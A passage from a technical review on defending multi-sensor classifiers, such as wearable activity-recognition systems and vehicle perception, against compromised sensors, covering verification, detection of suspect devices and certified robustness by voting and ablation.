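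The proof also doesn't show that the classifier's answers are right. A classifier that ignores all eight features satisfies the property, and so does one that never reaches 98% confidence. The property is therefore useful only if the classifier is also accurate on real data. Even then, it doesn't stop an attacker from making a genuine account look like spam.

The same kind of verifier could work for a wearable-sensor system if its classifier used decision trees, as in *HARNode*. But the eleven nodes in *HARNode* supply nearly 800 features, compared with 15 in the verified spam classifiers.

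When a classifier fails a check, a designer may want to know how much of the input space is affected. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) divide the possible inputs of a tree-based classifier into regions and estimate how many contain an input whose class would change if chosen features changed slightly. The estimate has a guaranteed margin of error at a stated confidence level. It doesn't show how often real readings fall in those regions.

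### Features that fix the prediction by themselves

Research on explaining classifiers offers a similar check for individual predictions. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees that no change to the other features can alter the predicted class. Researchers use such sets to show which features a prediction depends on. To test for redundancy, a designer can fix the chest and wrist features and check whether any ankle values would change the prediction. If none would, the designer has a certificate, or proof, that an attacker who controls only the ankle device cannot change that prediction.

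If the check fails, the sensors may still be redundant. In a classifier that adds up evidence from three devices, an extreme ankle value can outweigh the evidence from the other two, even when those two would give the right answer on their own. Every successful attack in the ankle experiment shows that the chest and wrist readings were not sufficient for that classifier, yet the FRM recognised most of the activities almost perfectly after the ankle device was removed.

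Much of the research is about finding a minimal sufficient set of features, which stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describe finding one by repeatedly calling a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a neural network. A minimal set can mislead a designer about which sensors are essential. If three sensors agree and the classifier takes a majority vote, any two of them form a minimal set. A search that returns the first two makes the first sensor look essential, although the second and third would have been enough. Testing whether a group of sensors is redundant is simpler and takes only one verifier call per recording and group.

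The main obstacle is the size of the network. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured how long their method takes to explain the classification of one handwritten digit:

| Non-linear units in the network | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| 20 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 74 minutes |

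For the two larger networks, the verifier could leave a pixel undecided when it ran out of time. In the largest network, it left an average of 249 of the 784 pixels undecided. Under the stricter definition, which has no undecided category, explaining how a network of that size classified one small colour photograph took more than seven hours.

A check of one sensor group would need far fewer calls than these explanations, but each call would be harder. De Palma and colleagues let a pixel's brightness change by at most a quarter of its full range in the digit tests, and by much less in the photographs. An attacker who controls a sensor can report any value the device allows, so a check of the ankle device would have to let 4,500 numbers in a ten-second recording each vary over their whole range. De Palma and colleagues' tests also used simpler kinds of network than the long short-term memory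 network in the Osaka experiments.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifiers still cannot handle state-of-the-art neural networks, but that features with only a few possible values don't need a verifier because a computer can try every value. If an ankle device reported only whether the shin was vertical, sloping or horizontal, a designer could run the classifier three times with the chest and wrist readings fixed. If all three answers matched, the ankle device could not change the answer for those chest and wrist readings.

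## How are compromised sensors found, and when does detection fail?

A system with enough redundancy can do without a compromised sensor group, but the operator must first identify the group. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) notes that monitoring each device separately fails against an intelligent attack such as a replay. A replayed ankle recording of someone sitting looks normal by itself and conflicts only with the other devices' data. The method that Kurniawan and colleagues published with the FRM in 2023 looks for such conflicts.

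### Comparing answers with and without each device

The operator doesn't know which sensors the attacker controls, but does know which ones could fall to the same attack. The algorithm takes these groups as given and works as follows:

1. Run the FRM with all the sensors.
2. Keep only the activities whose output exceeds a threshold α.
3. Run the FRM again without one sensor group.
4. Compare the two outputs for the activities kept in step 2. If they differ by more than a second threshold β, add every sensor in the group to the list of suspects.
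5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other groups.
6. Return the list. If it is empty, treat the input as genuine.

Suppose the wearer is standing, and an attacker uses the wrist device to make the system report walking. Let α be 0.70 and β be 0.10. With three devices, the algorithm runs the FRM four times:

| Sensors used | Output for standing | Output for walking | Change in walking | Suspect? |
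|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three devices | 0.08 | 0.96 | | |
| Without the chest | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.03 | No |
| Without the ankle | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | No |
| Without the wrist | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.94 | Yes |

Only walking exceeds 0.70 in the first run, so the algorithm ignores the outputs for standing. Removing the wrist device lowers the output for walking by 0.94, which makes that device the only suspect. The last row also contains the corrected answer, standing, so the operator doesn't need another run.

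### Results on two volunteers

Kurniawan and colleagues attacked recordings from the two volunteers whose data they had kept out of the FRM's training, taking over one device at a time. The attacker had full knowledge of the FRM, but they trained the attack only to raise the target activity's output when all the sensors were in use, not to evade the detector.

With suitable thresholds, the algorithm missed fewer than 3% of the attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 6% of the genuine windows. Raising either threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses. A false alarm rate of 6% is high for continuous monitoring. An hour contains 360 separate ten-second windows, so a wearer who is not under attack could set off about 21 false alarms an hour.

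These figures cover only successful attacks, which the researchers define as those that push the target's output above 0.60. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong answers, but an operator may also want to find a compromised device before an attack succeeds. Even a successful attack can go undetected if α is above 0.60. With α at 0.70, for example, the algorithm never examines an activity whose output an attack has raised to 0.65. Setting α no higher than the threshold for reporting an activity would prevent this.

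The researchers also measured how well the algorithm identifies compromised sensors. They report an overall recall (the share of compromised sensors that it flags) of 0.92 and an overall precision (the share of flagged sensors that are compromised) of 0.72.

The reported recall of 0.92 is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. Three devices and 132 ordered pairs of activities give 396 combinations, of which 265 have a recall figure. Most of the others have none because no attack succeeded. Of the 265 figures, 257 are 1.00 and the lowest is 0.79, and their simple average is 0.997. Weighting them by the number of attacks could give 0.92 only if at least 38% of all attacks fell into the eight combinations with recall below 1.00. Counting the missing figures as zero would give 0.67. The printed precision figures average 0.86, also well above the reported 0.72. Calculating precision over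 all flagged sensors together could explain part of that difference, because attacks that led to many false suspicions would then count for more.

### Why honest devices become suspects

The precision figures appear to count individual channels, of which the chest device has five and the others nine each. If so, the same mistake lowers precision by different amounts:

| Compromised device | Honest devices also flagged | Precision |
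|---|---|---|
| Chest | Wrist or ankle | 5/14 = 0.36 |
| Chest | Both | 5/23 = 0.22 |
| Wrist or ankle | Chest | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| Wrist or ankle | The other limb device | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| Wrist or ankle | Both | 9/23 = 0.39 |

These values recur in the published results, although one ankle figure of 0.21 is lower than this way of counting allows. When the attacker used the chest device to make lying down look like knee-bending, precision was 0.22, so the algorithm must have flagged all three devices almost every time, detecting the attack without indicating which device was compromised.

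On genuine data, an ideal FRM would rarely cause a false suspicion. If all the sensors together make the true activity almost certain, the FRM's output for that activity is close to 1. For β = 0.10, removing a device has to lower that output below 0.90 to make the device a suspect. Because the FRM's training inflates its outputs, this happens only if the true activity's probability drops below about 31%, so a device can be quite important without becoming a suspect. The false alarms must come mostly from the model's imperfections, for example when it reports an extra activity when all the sensors are present but not when a device is removed.

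During an attack, the activity being examined is the wrong one, and its high output may depend on uncompromised devices too. The 2022 ankle experiment showed that some attacks move the input to a region where the untouched readings also count towards the wrong class. Removing an uncompromised device can therefore lower the output as well. In the example above, if removing the chest device lowered the output for walking by 0.41, to 0.55, the algorithm would flag the chest along with the wrist.

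Kurniawan and colleagues consider recall more important than precision, because the operator can inspect the suspects and find the compromised one. This is sensible if a false suspicion leads only to an unnecessary inspection. But if the system automatically discards every suspect, each mistake reduces redundancy. With one compromised group and h honest groups removed, genuine readings from different classes have to differ on at least h + 2 groups. In a three-device system, discarding the compromised device and one honest device leaves only one. If that is the wrist device, the system may recognise walking poorly, since the wrist-only model recognised it just 53% of the time. If all three devices are suspects, discarding them leaves no readings to classify.

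A more careful operator would test each suspect device by removing it and checking whether the rest agree. In the example, removing the wrist device leaves the chest and ankle both indicating standing, whereas removing the chest device leaves the wrist and ankle in conflict. This only works if each remaining device can separate the two activities on its own, as the 2k + 1 condition requires.

The operator can also wait for more evidence. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole using a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. Their program combines successive alerts into a probability that each sensor is under attack. It disables only the suspect sensors, then recalculates the recent state of the cart and pole from the other sensors' stored readings. In the longer attacks,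 the pole fell in all 50 runs with each of the five comparison methods, but much less often with the new method.

Even so, one version of the defence kept flagging the encoder as possibly compromised after the attack on it had ended. The motion sensor was still under attack, and both sensors contribute to the estimate of the cart's speed, so the alerts were consistent with an attack on either one. A second version moved the cart in ways that would produce different readings depending on which sensor was under attack, and it stopped flagging the encoder sooner. A system of worn sensors can't move its wearer, but it could ask them to raise an arm. The simulated attacks added fixed offsets to the readings, and the attacker did not react to the defence.

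### Can an attacker avoid the signal?

Kurniawan and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot avoid the change their method relies on. A successful attack has to change the answer through the compromised sensors, and the attacker cannot influence the FRM's output when those sensors are removed. The second claim is correct when the attacker controls a single group. But the conclusion that removing those sensors must change the output also requires the uncompromised sensors to rule out the target activity.

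Suppose the algorithm examines the target activity because its output exceeds 0.70. The attack goes unnoticed if the output stays within 0.10 of that value after the compromised group is removed, which requires the honest sensors alone to produce an output of at least 0.60. In an ideal FRM, an output of 0.60 corresponds to a probability of only about 7%, so detection can fail even when the honest sensors' readings make the false activity unlikely, as long as they don't rule it out.

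The researchers acknowledge this limit. They say detection misses compromised sensors when the remaining devices cannot distinguish the target activity from the true one, and they propose adding sensors. So the attacker can't create this ambiguity but may benefit where it already exists. Detection and recovery then fail together, because the system needs the same redundancy to reveal the attack and to classify without the compromised group.

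Detection can also fail when the attacker controls two groups and the algorithm removes only one at a time. If either group alone can keep the false activity's output high, removing the other changes little and neither becomes a suspect. The operator could remove each pair of groups as well, but ten devices would then require 55 removals instead of ten. With three devices, removing a pair leaves only one for comparison, and removing two honest devices will often change the output too. The published tests cover only one compromised device, so they don't measure the missed attacks or the additional false suspicions.

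### Detection compared with criticality

This explanation of missed attacks makes a prediction. Criticality is the average output for a wrong activity without a given group, so detection should fail most often where criticality is high. The published results do not follow that pattern:

| Compromised device | True activity | Target activity | Criticality | Compromised device found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
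| Wrist | Standing | Sitting | 0.05 | 79% |
| Wrist | Jogging | Running | 0.31 | 82% |
| Chest | Climbing stairs | Sitting | 0.00 | 86% |
| Ankle | Bending the knees | Bending at the waist | 0.57 | 91% |
| Ankle | Walking | Climbing stairs | 0.91 | 100% |
| Wrist | Sitting | Raising the arms | 0.92 | 100% |
| Wrist | Sitting | Standing | 0.97 | 100% |
| Wrist | Raising the arms | Standing | 0.99 | 100% |

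Of the nine criticality values above 0.50, eight belong to attacks whose source the algorithm always found. The attacks between sitting and standing show the contradiction most clearly. With thresholds of 0.70 and 0.10, a criticality of 0.05 means that the other devices leave sitting as a possible answer in at most about 9% of the standing recordings, but the algorithm failed to flag the wrist in 21% of the attacks. In the other direction, a criticality of 0.97 means that removing the wrist device could lower the output for standing by more than 0.10 in at most about a third of the recordings, but the algorithm flagged the wrist every time. The researchers don't state which thresholds they used for these figures, and a change in another activity's output could also have exposed the attack. But neither different thresholds nor such a change explains why the two directions appear to be reversed.

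The criticality values also conflict with the precision figures, and retraining the FRM would explain both mismatches. Kurniawan's 2024 thesis describes retraining the FRM with the same settings for the criticality analysis. In the detection experiment, the precision for sitting without the wrist device was 76%, so for every 100 windows of sitting, the FRM wrongly attached that label to about 31 others. If most of those were windows of standing, the model often kept sitting as a possible label while the wearer stood, which is the direction in which detection failed. The precision for standing was 100%, so the model hardly ever kept standing as a possible label while the wearer sat, and detection in that direction was perfect. The model behind the criticality table did keep standing as a possible label while the wearer sat.

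Other explanations fit less well. If someone had accidentally swapped the two directions in the table, a criticality of 0.97 for standing and sitting would predict far more misses than 21%. Different recordings wouldn't fully explain the results either. If the criticality values cover all ten volunteers equally, the average output for standing would still be at least 0.82 while the two test volunteers were sitting, and the precision for standing could not exceed 64%.

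The detection results therefore support the proposed mechanism for this pair of activities, but the criticality table can't confirm it. A direct test would involve calculating both measures from the same trained model and recordings, then checking, window by window, whether the missed attacks are those in which the uncompromised sensors don't rule out the target activity.

### Consistency checks and attackers who know about them

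Research on vehicles has moved towards similar comparisons between sensors. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, calls for systems that detect contradictions between cameras, LiDAR and radar, because attacks on each cause a different kind of error. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector trained to look for disagreements between cameras with overlapping views and between successive images.

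Some checks need only one sensor. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compare the results of different tasks on the same image, such as finding objects and tracing their outlines. They report an AUC of 99.9% for the attacks they considered. Such a check can reveal that an image has been altered, but it doesn't give the system an uncompromised sensor from which to recover the right answer.

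A comparison between sensors must also cover the property the attacker changes. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) describes an attack that makes a pedestrian appear farther away in the LiDAR data. The pedestrian is still in the expected place in the camera image, so a check that compares only image positions detects no problem. As with the Osaka detector, the uncompromised sensor's data is compatible with the false answer. The paper proposes comparing a fuller description of the scene, including how the objects relate to each other, which revealed the contradiction in the case studies.

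*Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that an attacker who knows how measurements relate to each other can often get past such comparisons. In *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They simulated up to 50 sensors that all report a vehicle's position. Their basic check forecasts the next reading from earlier readings it accepted, and rejects any sensor whose reading is too far from the forecast.

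Against attackers who didn't know about the check, the system was as accurate as an ideal one given a list of the false sensors, even with 40 of the 50 sensors under attack, where a majority vote would fail. The check can succeed because the forecast provides more evidence, but only if earlier readings are trustworthy.

An attacker who knows the check can keep the false values within the range it accepts. When such an attacker targeted 40 sensors, the worst-case error was about 3.8 times that of the ideal system. Fang and colleagues added a second check, which looks for unusual concentrations of similar values. It reduced the worst-case error to about twice the ideal, even when the attacker knew about both checks. But the stricter checks also reject genuine readings, which made the error about 1.8 times as large when there was no attack. The result may not apply to wearable devices, because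 the simulated sensors all measured the same quantity with independent noise.

A check that misses some attacks can still limit what an attacker can do. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) considers uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary vessels. The defence compares the type of vessel a camera recognises with the vessel's movement on radar. The attacker can change the boat's appearance but cannot falsify the radar measurement, so the boat must move like the vessel it imitates to avoid an alarm.

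A check on how quickly boats closed in on their target flagged 94–95% of simulated attackers that were disguised as recreational craft and headed straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone flagged 12%. Together, the two checks falsely flagged 4.9% of ordinary vessels and 12.3% of recreational ones. Attackers who know the limits can stay below them, but they then take longer to reach the target. The tests used position reports broadcast by real ships instead of radar data, so radar tracking errors could change these rates.

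Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence when one cause can make them all wrong. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack in which a single physical object deceives a camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Removing any one of these sensors would leave the other two still giving the false answer. A designer who expects such attacks should put all three in the same sensor group, even if they run on separate devices with separate software.

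## Can a classifier resist compromised sensors without finding them?

A classifier can limit how much any one sensor affects its answer, even when the operator can't tell which sensors are compromised. The usual method is to train a separate small classifier, or submodel, on each group of sensors and output the class that gets the most votes. A false reading can then change only its own group's vote.

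### What the lead in a vote proves

An attacker who controls one group can move one vote from the leading class to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two. An attacker who controls k groups can shrink it by at most 2k. If the leading class is more than 2k votes ahead of every other class, no change to any k groups can alter the result, so the lead is a certificate for that prediction. If it is exactly 2k votes ahead, the attacker can force a tie, and the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule.

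When only two classes receive votes, the possible results are:

| Groups | Vote | Lead | False groups it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2–1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5–0 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 7–0 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 6–1 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 5–2 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 4–3 | 1 | 0 |

A correct result is harder to overturn when the wrong votes are split among different classes. With seven groups, one compromised group can overturn a 4–3 vote, but overturning a 4–1–1–1 vote takes two.

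The operator sees only the votes that arrive, some of which may already be false. The argument still works, because restoring up to k groups to their genuine values can't overturn a lead of more than 2k either. The system therefore gives the same answer as it would have without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, since the submodels can make mistakes on genuine readings, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system both classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of changes.

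### The price of separate votes

After a known group is removed, a classifier can identify the class from the remaining groups together. A three-group vote, however, certifies an answer only if every submodel reaches it on its own, which neither submodel could do in the staircase-lamp example.

Suppose there are two classes, and each submodel is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The certified accuracy is then:

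| Groups | No false groups | 1 false group | 2 false groups | 3 false groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 72.9% | none | none |
| 5 | 99.1% | 91.9% | 59.0% | none |
| 7 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 85.0% | 47.8% |

More groups help only if the submodels stay accurate. If a designer splits a fixed set of sensors into seven groups instead of three and each submodel's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the certified accuracy against one false group drops from 72.9% to 64.7%.

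The Osaka group's single-device models from 2022 allow an estimate for worn sensors. For each activity, the share of test windows that a vote of the three models would certify against one compromised device is at most the lowest of their recalls and at least 100% minus the sum of their miss rates. Averaged over the twelve activities, this share would be between about 73% and 80%. For standing, it would be at most 48%, the chest model's recall. An operator who knew which device to remove could do much better, since the FRM's average recall was 99% after any single removal.

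*Sensor failure tolerable machine learning-based food quality prediction model* (2020) describes an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors that assesses food by its smell. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each feature, combined the classifiers by plurality vote, and used the system to assess cuts of beef. They were concerned about ageing sensors, not attackers. Earlier methods often tried to correct a failed sensor's data, whereas this system ignores the sensor. The researchers call the results promising.

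### Randomized ablation

A vote with one submodel per feature fails on images, because a single pixel can't identify a digit. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, used random groups that overlap:

1. Keep s randomly chosen pixels of the image and mark all the others as missing.
2. Classify what is left.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and output the most common answer.

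Let m be the number of pixels in the image, and suppose the attacker alters k of them. The share of all possible samples that include at least one altered pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(m − k, s) / C(m, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The attacker can change the answer only for those samples. If a class wins a share p of all the samples, it therefore keeps at least p − Δ, and its victory is certain if p − Δ is more than one half.

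An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each sample keeps 45 and the attacker alters 8, Δ is 0.38, so the class needs more than 88% of the votes for a certificate. If the attacker alters 12, more than half of the samples contain an altered pixel and none is possible.

The choice of s is a compromise between accuracy and certified robustness. With 5 pixels per sample, the system classified only 32% of the digits correctly. With 45, it classified 96.7% correctly and certified at least half of the test images against 8 altered pixels. With 100, accuracy rose to 98.8%, but this median certificate fell to 4 pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, achieving a median certificate of 7 pixels reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 78.3%. Because the system draws random samples instead of trying every combination, each certificate holds only with 95% confidence.

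Levine and Feizi also encoded missing pixels differently from real ones. They represented a pixel of brightness v by the pair (v, 1 − v) and a missing pixel by (0, 0), which no real brightness produces. An FRM that sets removed features to zero has no such marker. The specific marker mattered little. Filling the gaps with average grey lowered accuracy by only about half a point, because average grey is rare in real images and missing pixels could still be identified. A rival method filled the gaps with random colours, which made missing pixels hard to distinguish from real ones, and its median certificate on MNIST was only 4 pixels, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's method.

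The same counting works for devices. Suppose each pair of devices has its own submodel and one device is false. With three devices, two of the three pairs contain the false one, so the attacker controls the majority. With five devices, four of the ten pairs contain it, and the system can certify an answer if all ten agree. With seven, six of the 21 pairs contain it, and 17 matching votes are enough. A designer with at least five devices can therefore let submodels use patterns between two devices and still obtain a certificate.

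### Feature partition aggregation

Hammoudeh and Lowd returned to fixed groups that don't overlap in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023). In their method, feature partition aggregation, each submodel uses only its own group of features, in both training and prediction. An attacker who controls a sensor before training can falsify its values in every training recording, and randomized ablation gives no protection against that. With separate submodels, the false training data still affect only one vote.

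The certificates are also exact, and they take one run of each submodel, fewer than 200 runs in most cases. The version of randomized ablation in the comparison, which uses a tighter proof than the original, takes up to 100,000. The table shows the setting of each method that gave the largest median certificate:

| Data | Partition: altered features withstood | Partition: accuracy | Ablation: altered features withstood | Ablation: accuracy |
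|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST digits | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Temperature forecasts | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| House prices | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

A temperature forecast counts as correct if it is within 3°C, and a price estimate if it is within 15%. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned their method to match the ablation certificates rather than exceed them, it was more accurate than ablation on all four data sets, by 3 to 17 points. For the temperatures and prices, it also had the advantage of decision trees, which ablation can't easily use, but it still did better than ablation with linear submodels.

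Part of the gain on images comes from a run-off election, in which the top two classes go to a second round and every submodel votes for whichever of them it scores higher. Suppose seven submodels cast four votes for standing, two for sitting and one for lying down. A single false group could erase the two-vote lead and force a tie. If the submodel that chose lying down scores standing above sitting, the run-off result is 5–2, which one false group can't reverse. The full certificate also requires that the attacker can't change which classes reach the second round. Run-offs raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

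Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each submodel pixels spread evenly across the image, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. This raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with a random division. A designer of worn sensors can't spread features this way, because if the nine ankle features went to nine different submodels, one compromised device could falsify nine votes. The features have to be divided by sensor group, even if some groups then have much less information than others. The pixel results therefore can't predict how many compromised devices a vote would withstand.

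Stronger certificates are possible when the designer knows which features an attack can alter. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs against 24 altered pixels in any arrangement. A defence built for a particular patch shape certified 72.7% for the most favourable shape of 24 pixels and 0% for the least favourable. A defence built around sensor groups could also lose its certificates if the designer guesses the groups wrongly.

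*CARVY-FL* (2026) applies the lead certificate beyond sensors, to groups of participants who jointly train a model, some of whom may be malicious.

### Several kinds of input, and patterns across them

Randomized ablation works poorly when one input has far more elements than another. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, tested a system that recognises emotions from clips with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. Randomized ablation over a single combined list kept 3,000 frames per sample, of which only about four were images. MMCert samples each kind of input separately, keeping 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames in this test. When the attacker could alter eight frames of each kind, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the clips, while randomized ablation certified none.

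That comparison exaggerates the difference. With 16 altered frames, about 46% of the ablation samples contain at least one altered frame, so a certificate requires more than 96% of the votes. But the researchers drew only 100 samples per clip. Even if all 100 answers agree, the lower bound on the vote share at 99.9% confidence is only about 93%, so ablation could not have certified any clip, however good its classifier was. The same limit explains why MMCert's own certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could alter ten frames of each kind. It stayed above 40% when the attacker could only add that many frames, and above 60% when the attacker could only delete them.

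MMCert does not protect against an attacker who takes over a whole camera. Every image frame would then be false, so every sample would contain false frames and Δ would be 1. The method is suited to attacks that alter a few frames from each source. Defending against a compromised device requires submodels that don't use data from that device.

All of these methods also need the class to be recognisable from part of the input. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, tested this on memes whose picture and caption are each harmless but offensive together. They took about 100 memes that a safety detector had correctly flagged and sampled them in the style of MMCert. Even when each sample kept half of the words and half of the image patches, the detector flagged only 12% of the samples on average, and no memes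 could be certified. Nor could any be certified when the samples kept the whole image and 20% of the text, or the reverse. Extra training on incomplete memes could help only to a limited extent, because if the meaning depends on one word and one patch, a sample that keeps half of the words and half of the patches contains both only a quarter of the time.

Delattre and colleagues add random noise to the image instead of deleting parts of it, which preserves more of these combinations. Their certificate covers changes to a few words together with a small overall change to the image. A compromised sensor can report anything, so a certificate that covers only small changes usually doesn't protect against it.

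### Removing two groups at a time

Certified accuracy has recently improved for attacks confined to one patch of an image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) builds on PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image with masks and compares the network's predictions. On German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the original defence certified 1.7% of the images with one network and 4.8% with another. After the researchers trained the same networks on masked images, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The researchers trained each network once and tested 2,000 images, but the gains are far too large to be due to chance. As with missing sensors, the networks had failed mainly because they had not been trained on incomplete inputs.

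PatchCleanser is of interest here because its procedure carries over to sensor groups. For one false group in an unknown position, it would work as follows:

1. Run the classifier without each group in turn. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the most common one, and repeat the run that produced it with each of the other groups removed as well. If the answer never changes, output it.
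3. If no such answer survives, output the most common one.

The result is guaranteed to be right if the classifier classifies the genuine reading correctly with any one or two groups removed. One of the runs in step 1 leaves out the false group, so its answer is right and stays right after any second removal. If another run gives a wrong answer, that answer changes when the second removal takes out the false group, because only genuine data remains.

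With three devices, this procedure is as demanding as a vote, since removing two leaves a single device. With five, the classifier always has at least three devices, so it can use patterns across them, whereas a vote would need four of the five submodels to be right on their own. The procedure takes at most 15 runs for five devices and needs no more redundancy than the 2k + 1 condition requires. But it depends on one network working well after any two devices are removed, and the published FRM tests cover only single removals.

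A designer can also settle for a guaranteed alarm instead of a guaranteed answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) takes this approach. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a patch covering 2% of the image, its method HiCert reached certified accuracies of 70.1% and 73.6% with two kinds of network. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 64.9% and 57.8%. Stricter settings certify more images but raise more false alarms. These percentages aren't comparable with those for traffic signs, because an alarm doesn't provide an answer.

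### Training one model to withstand a bad source

A single network that combines all the sensors can learn joint patterns that separate submodels miss. Several researchers have tried to make such networks robust by training them on attacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* that Kim and Ghosh (2019) found that training against disturbances in one source may not work, while training against disturbances in all sources protects against a single bad source. Kim and Ghosh tested random noise rather than attacks.

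Wang, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with attacks on systems that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists from camera and LiDAR data. Before any special training, networks that used both sensors withstood single-sensor attacks better than networks that used one. Training the two-sensor networks on attacked camera images to resist such attacks often made them worse. The network that merges the two inputs at the start fell from 0.361 to 0.200 on the standard detection score for unaltered data, below the 0.322 of a camera-only network. The training also reduced robustness to most camera attacks.

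Training against attacks on one sensor also made the networks more vulnerable to attacks on the other, probably because a network learns to rely less on the sensor attacked in training and more on the other. Training on attacks against both sensors reduced these side effects but improved robustness only slightly. Training on attacks confined to the cars in the image worked better than training on attacks on the whole image, which made the network too conservative. The test set had only 202 frames, though a second driving data set gave similar results.

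A network can also give less weight to a source that seems unreliable. In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026), each source has an estimated uncertainty, and very uncertain sources lose their influence. Under heavy audio noise, this system was 71.2% accurate, while the accuracy of a standard way of combining sources fell from 80.3% to 45.3%. The system was also 71.2% accurate on one data set with the audio missing, which suggests that it had in effect removed the noisy audio.

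Noise makes a source look uncertain, but an attacker can supply a clear, false signal. Weighting sources by their uncertainty can even help the attacker. The survey *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack on a vehicle's positioning system that combines GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors. When the LiDAR and motion measurements were both uncertain, the system relied mainly on GPS, so an attacker could control the result with false GPS signals.

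Large general-purpose models can also depend too much on one source. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave ten models, including Gemini 2.5, a video, a sound and a text that all showed the same thing, such as a barking dog. People could identify the subject from any one of the three at least 93% of the time. The researchers then replaced one input with material about something else, so two of the three still agreed. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points and replacing the video by 6.1, while replacing the sound had little effect. The models didn't weigh the three inputs equally, as a majority vote would.

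A designer can instead put a fixed limit on each source's influence. *SAGG* (2026) gives a certificate for models that process each source separately and add up the scores. If the winning class leads by a margin M, and a change of size 1 in one source can change the scores by at most L, no change smaller than M / (2L) in that source can alter the answer. The certificate normally covers only small changes, but if the source's whole range of possible values is smaller than M / (2L), it covers any value an attacker could make that source report.

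### Removing the false sensor or outvoting it

Once an operator has found and removed the false sensor, the classifier can combine data from all the others, including to identify classes that no single sensor could. Removal can help even when a source is only partly corrupted. Xia and colleagues found that partly corrupted RFID data could harm activity recognition more than missing RFID data did.

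For the three worn devices, the detector described in the previous section missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks, and the FRM recognised most activities well after a removal. These results look clearly better than those of the vote, which certifies 73% to 80% of the windows, but they come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The vote's certificates hold whatever the attacker knows or does, as long as only one device is false. Detection therefore makes sense against faults and unsophisticated attacks, while certificates are worth their drawbacks when a capable attacker is likely and the system has five or more separate groups.

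The two methods can also support each other. A submodel whose output keeps differing from the others' may depend on a compromised sensor, although it may simply be inaccurate. For systems that vote over random subsets of features, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) scores how much each feature contributed to the answer. It aims to guarantee that if an attacker changes the answer by altering a few features, those features rank among the most important. The operator would then know which sensors to inspect.

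## Which sensors should be added?

Removing a false sensor and outvoting it both depend on existing redundancy. Where two classes have too little redundancy, the designer has to add sensors. In 2024, Kurniawan and colleagues proposed a procedure for this based on criticality, the FRM's average output for a wrong class after a sensor group is removed.

### The design loop

1. Build the system with the existing sensors and train the FRM.
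2. Decide which pairs of classes the application has to tell apart. A service that only measures how long someone exercises may not need to separate jogging from running.
3. List the groups of sensors that could fall to the same attacker because they share a place, a type or an operating system, and judge how likely each case is.
4. Calculate the criticality of the likely groups for the important pairs.
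5. If a value exceeds a chosen threshold, add sensors and go through the steps again with the larger system.

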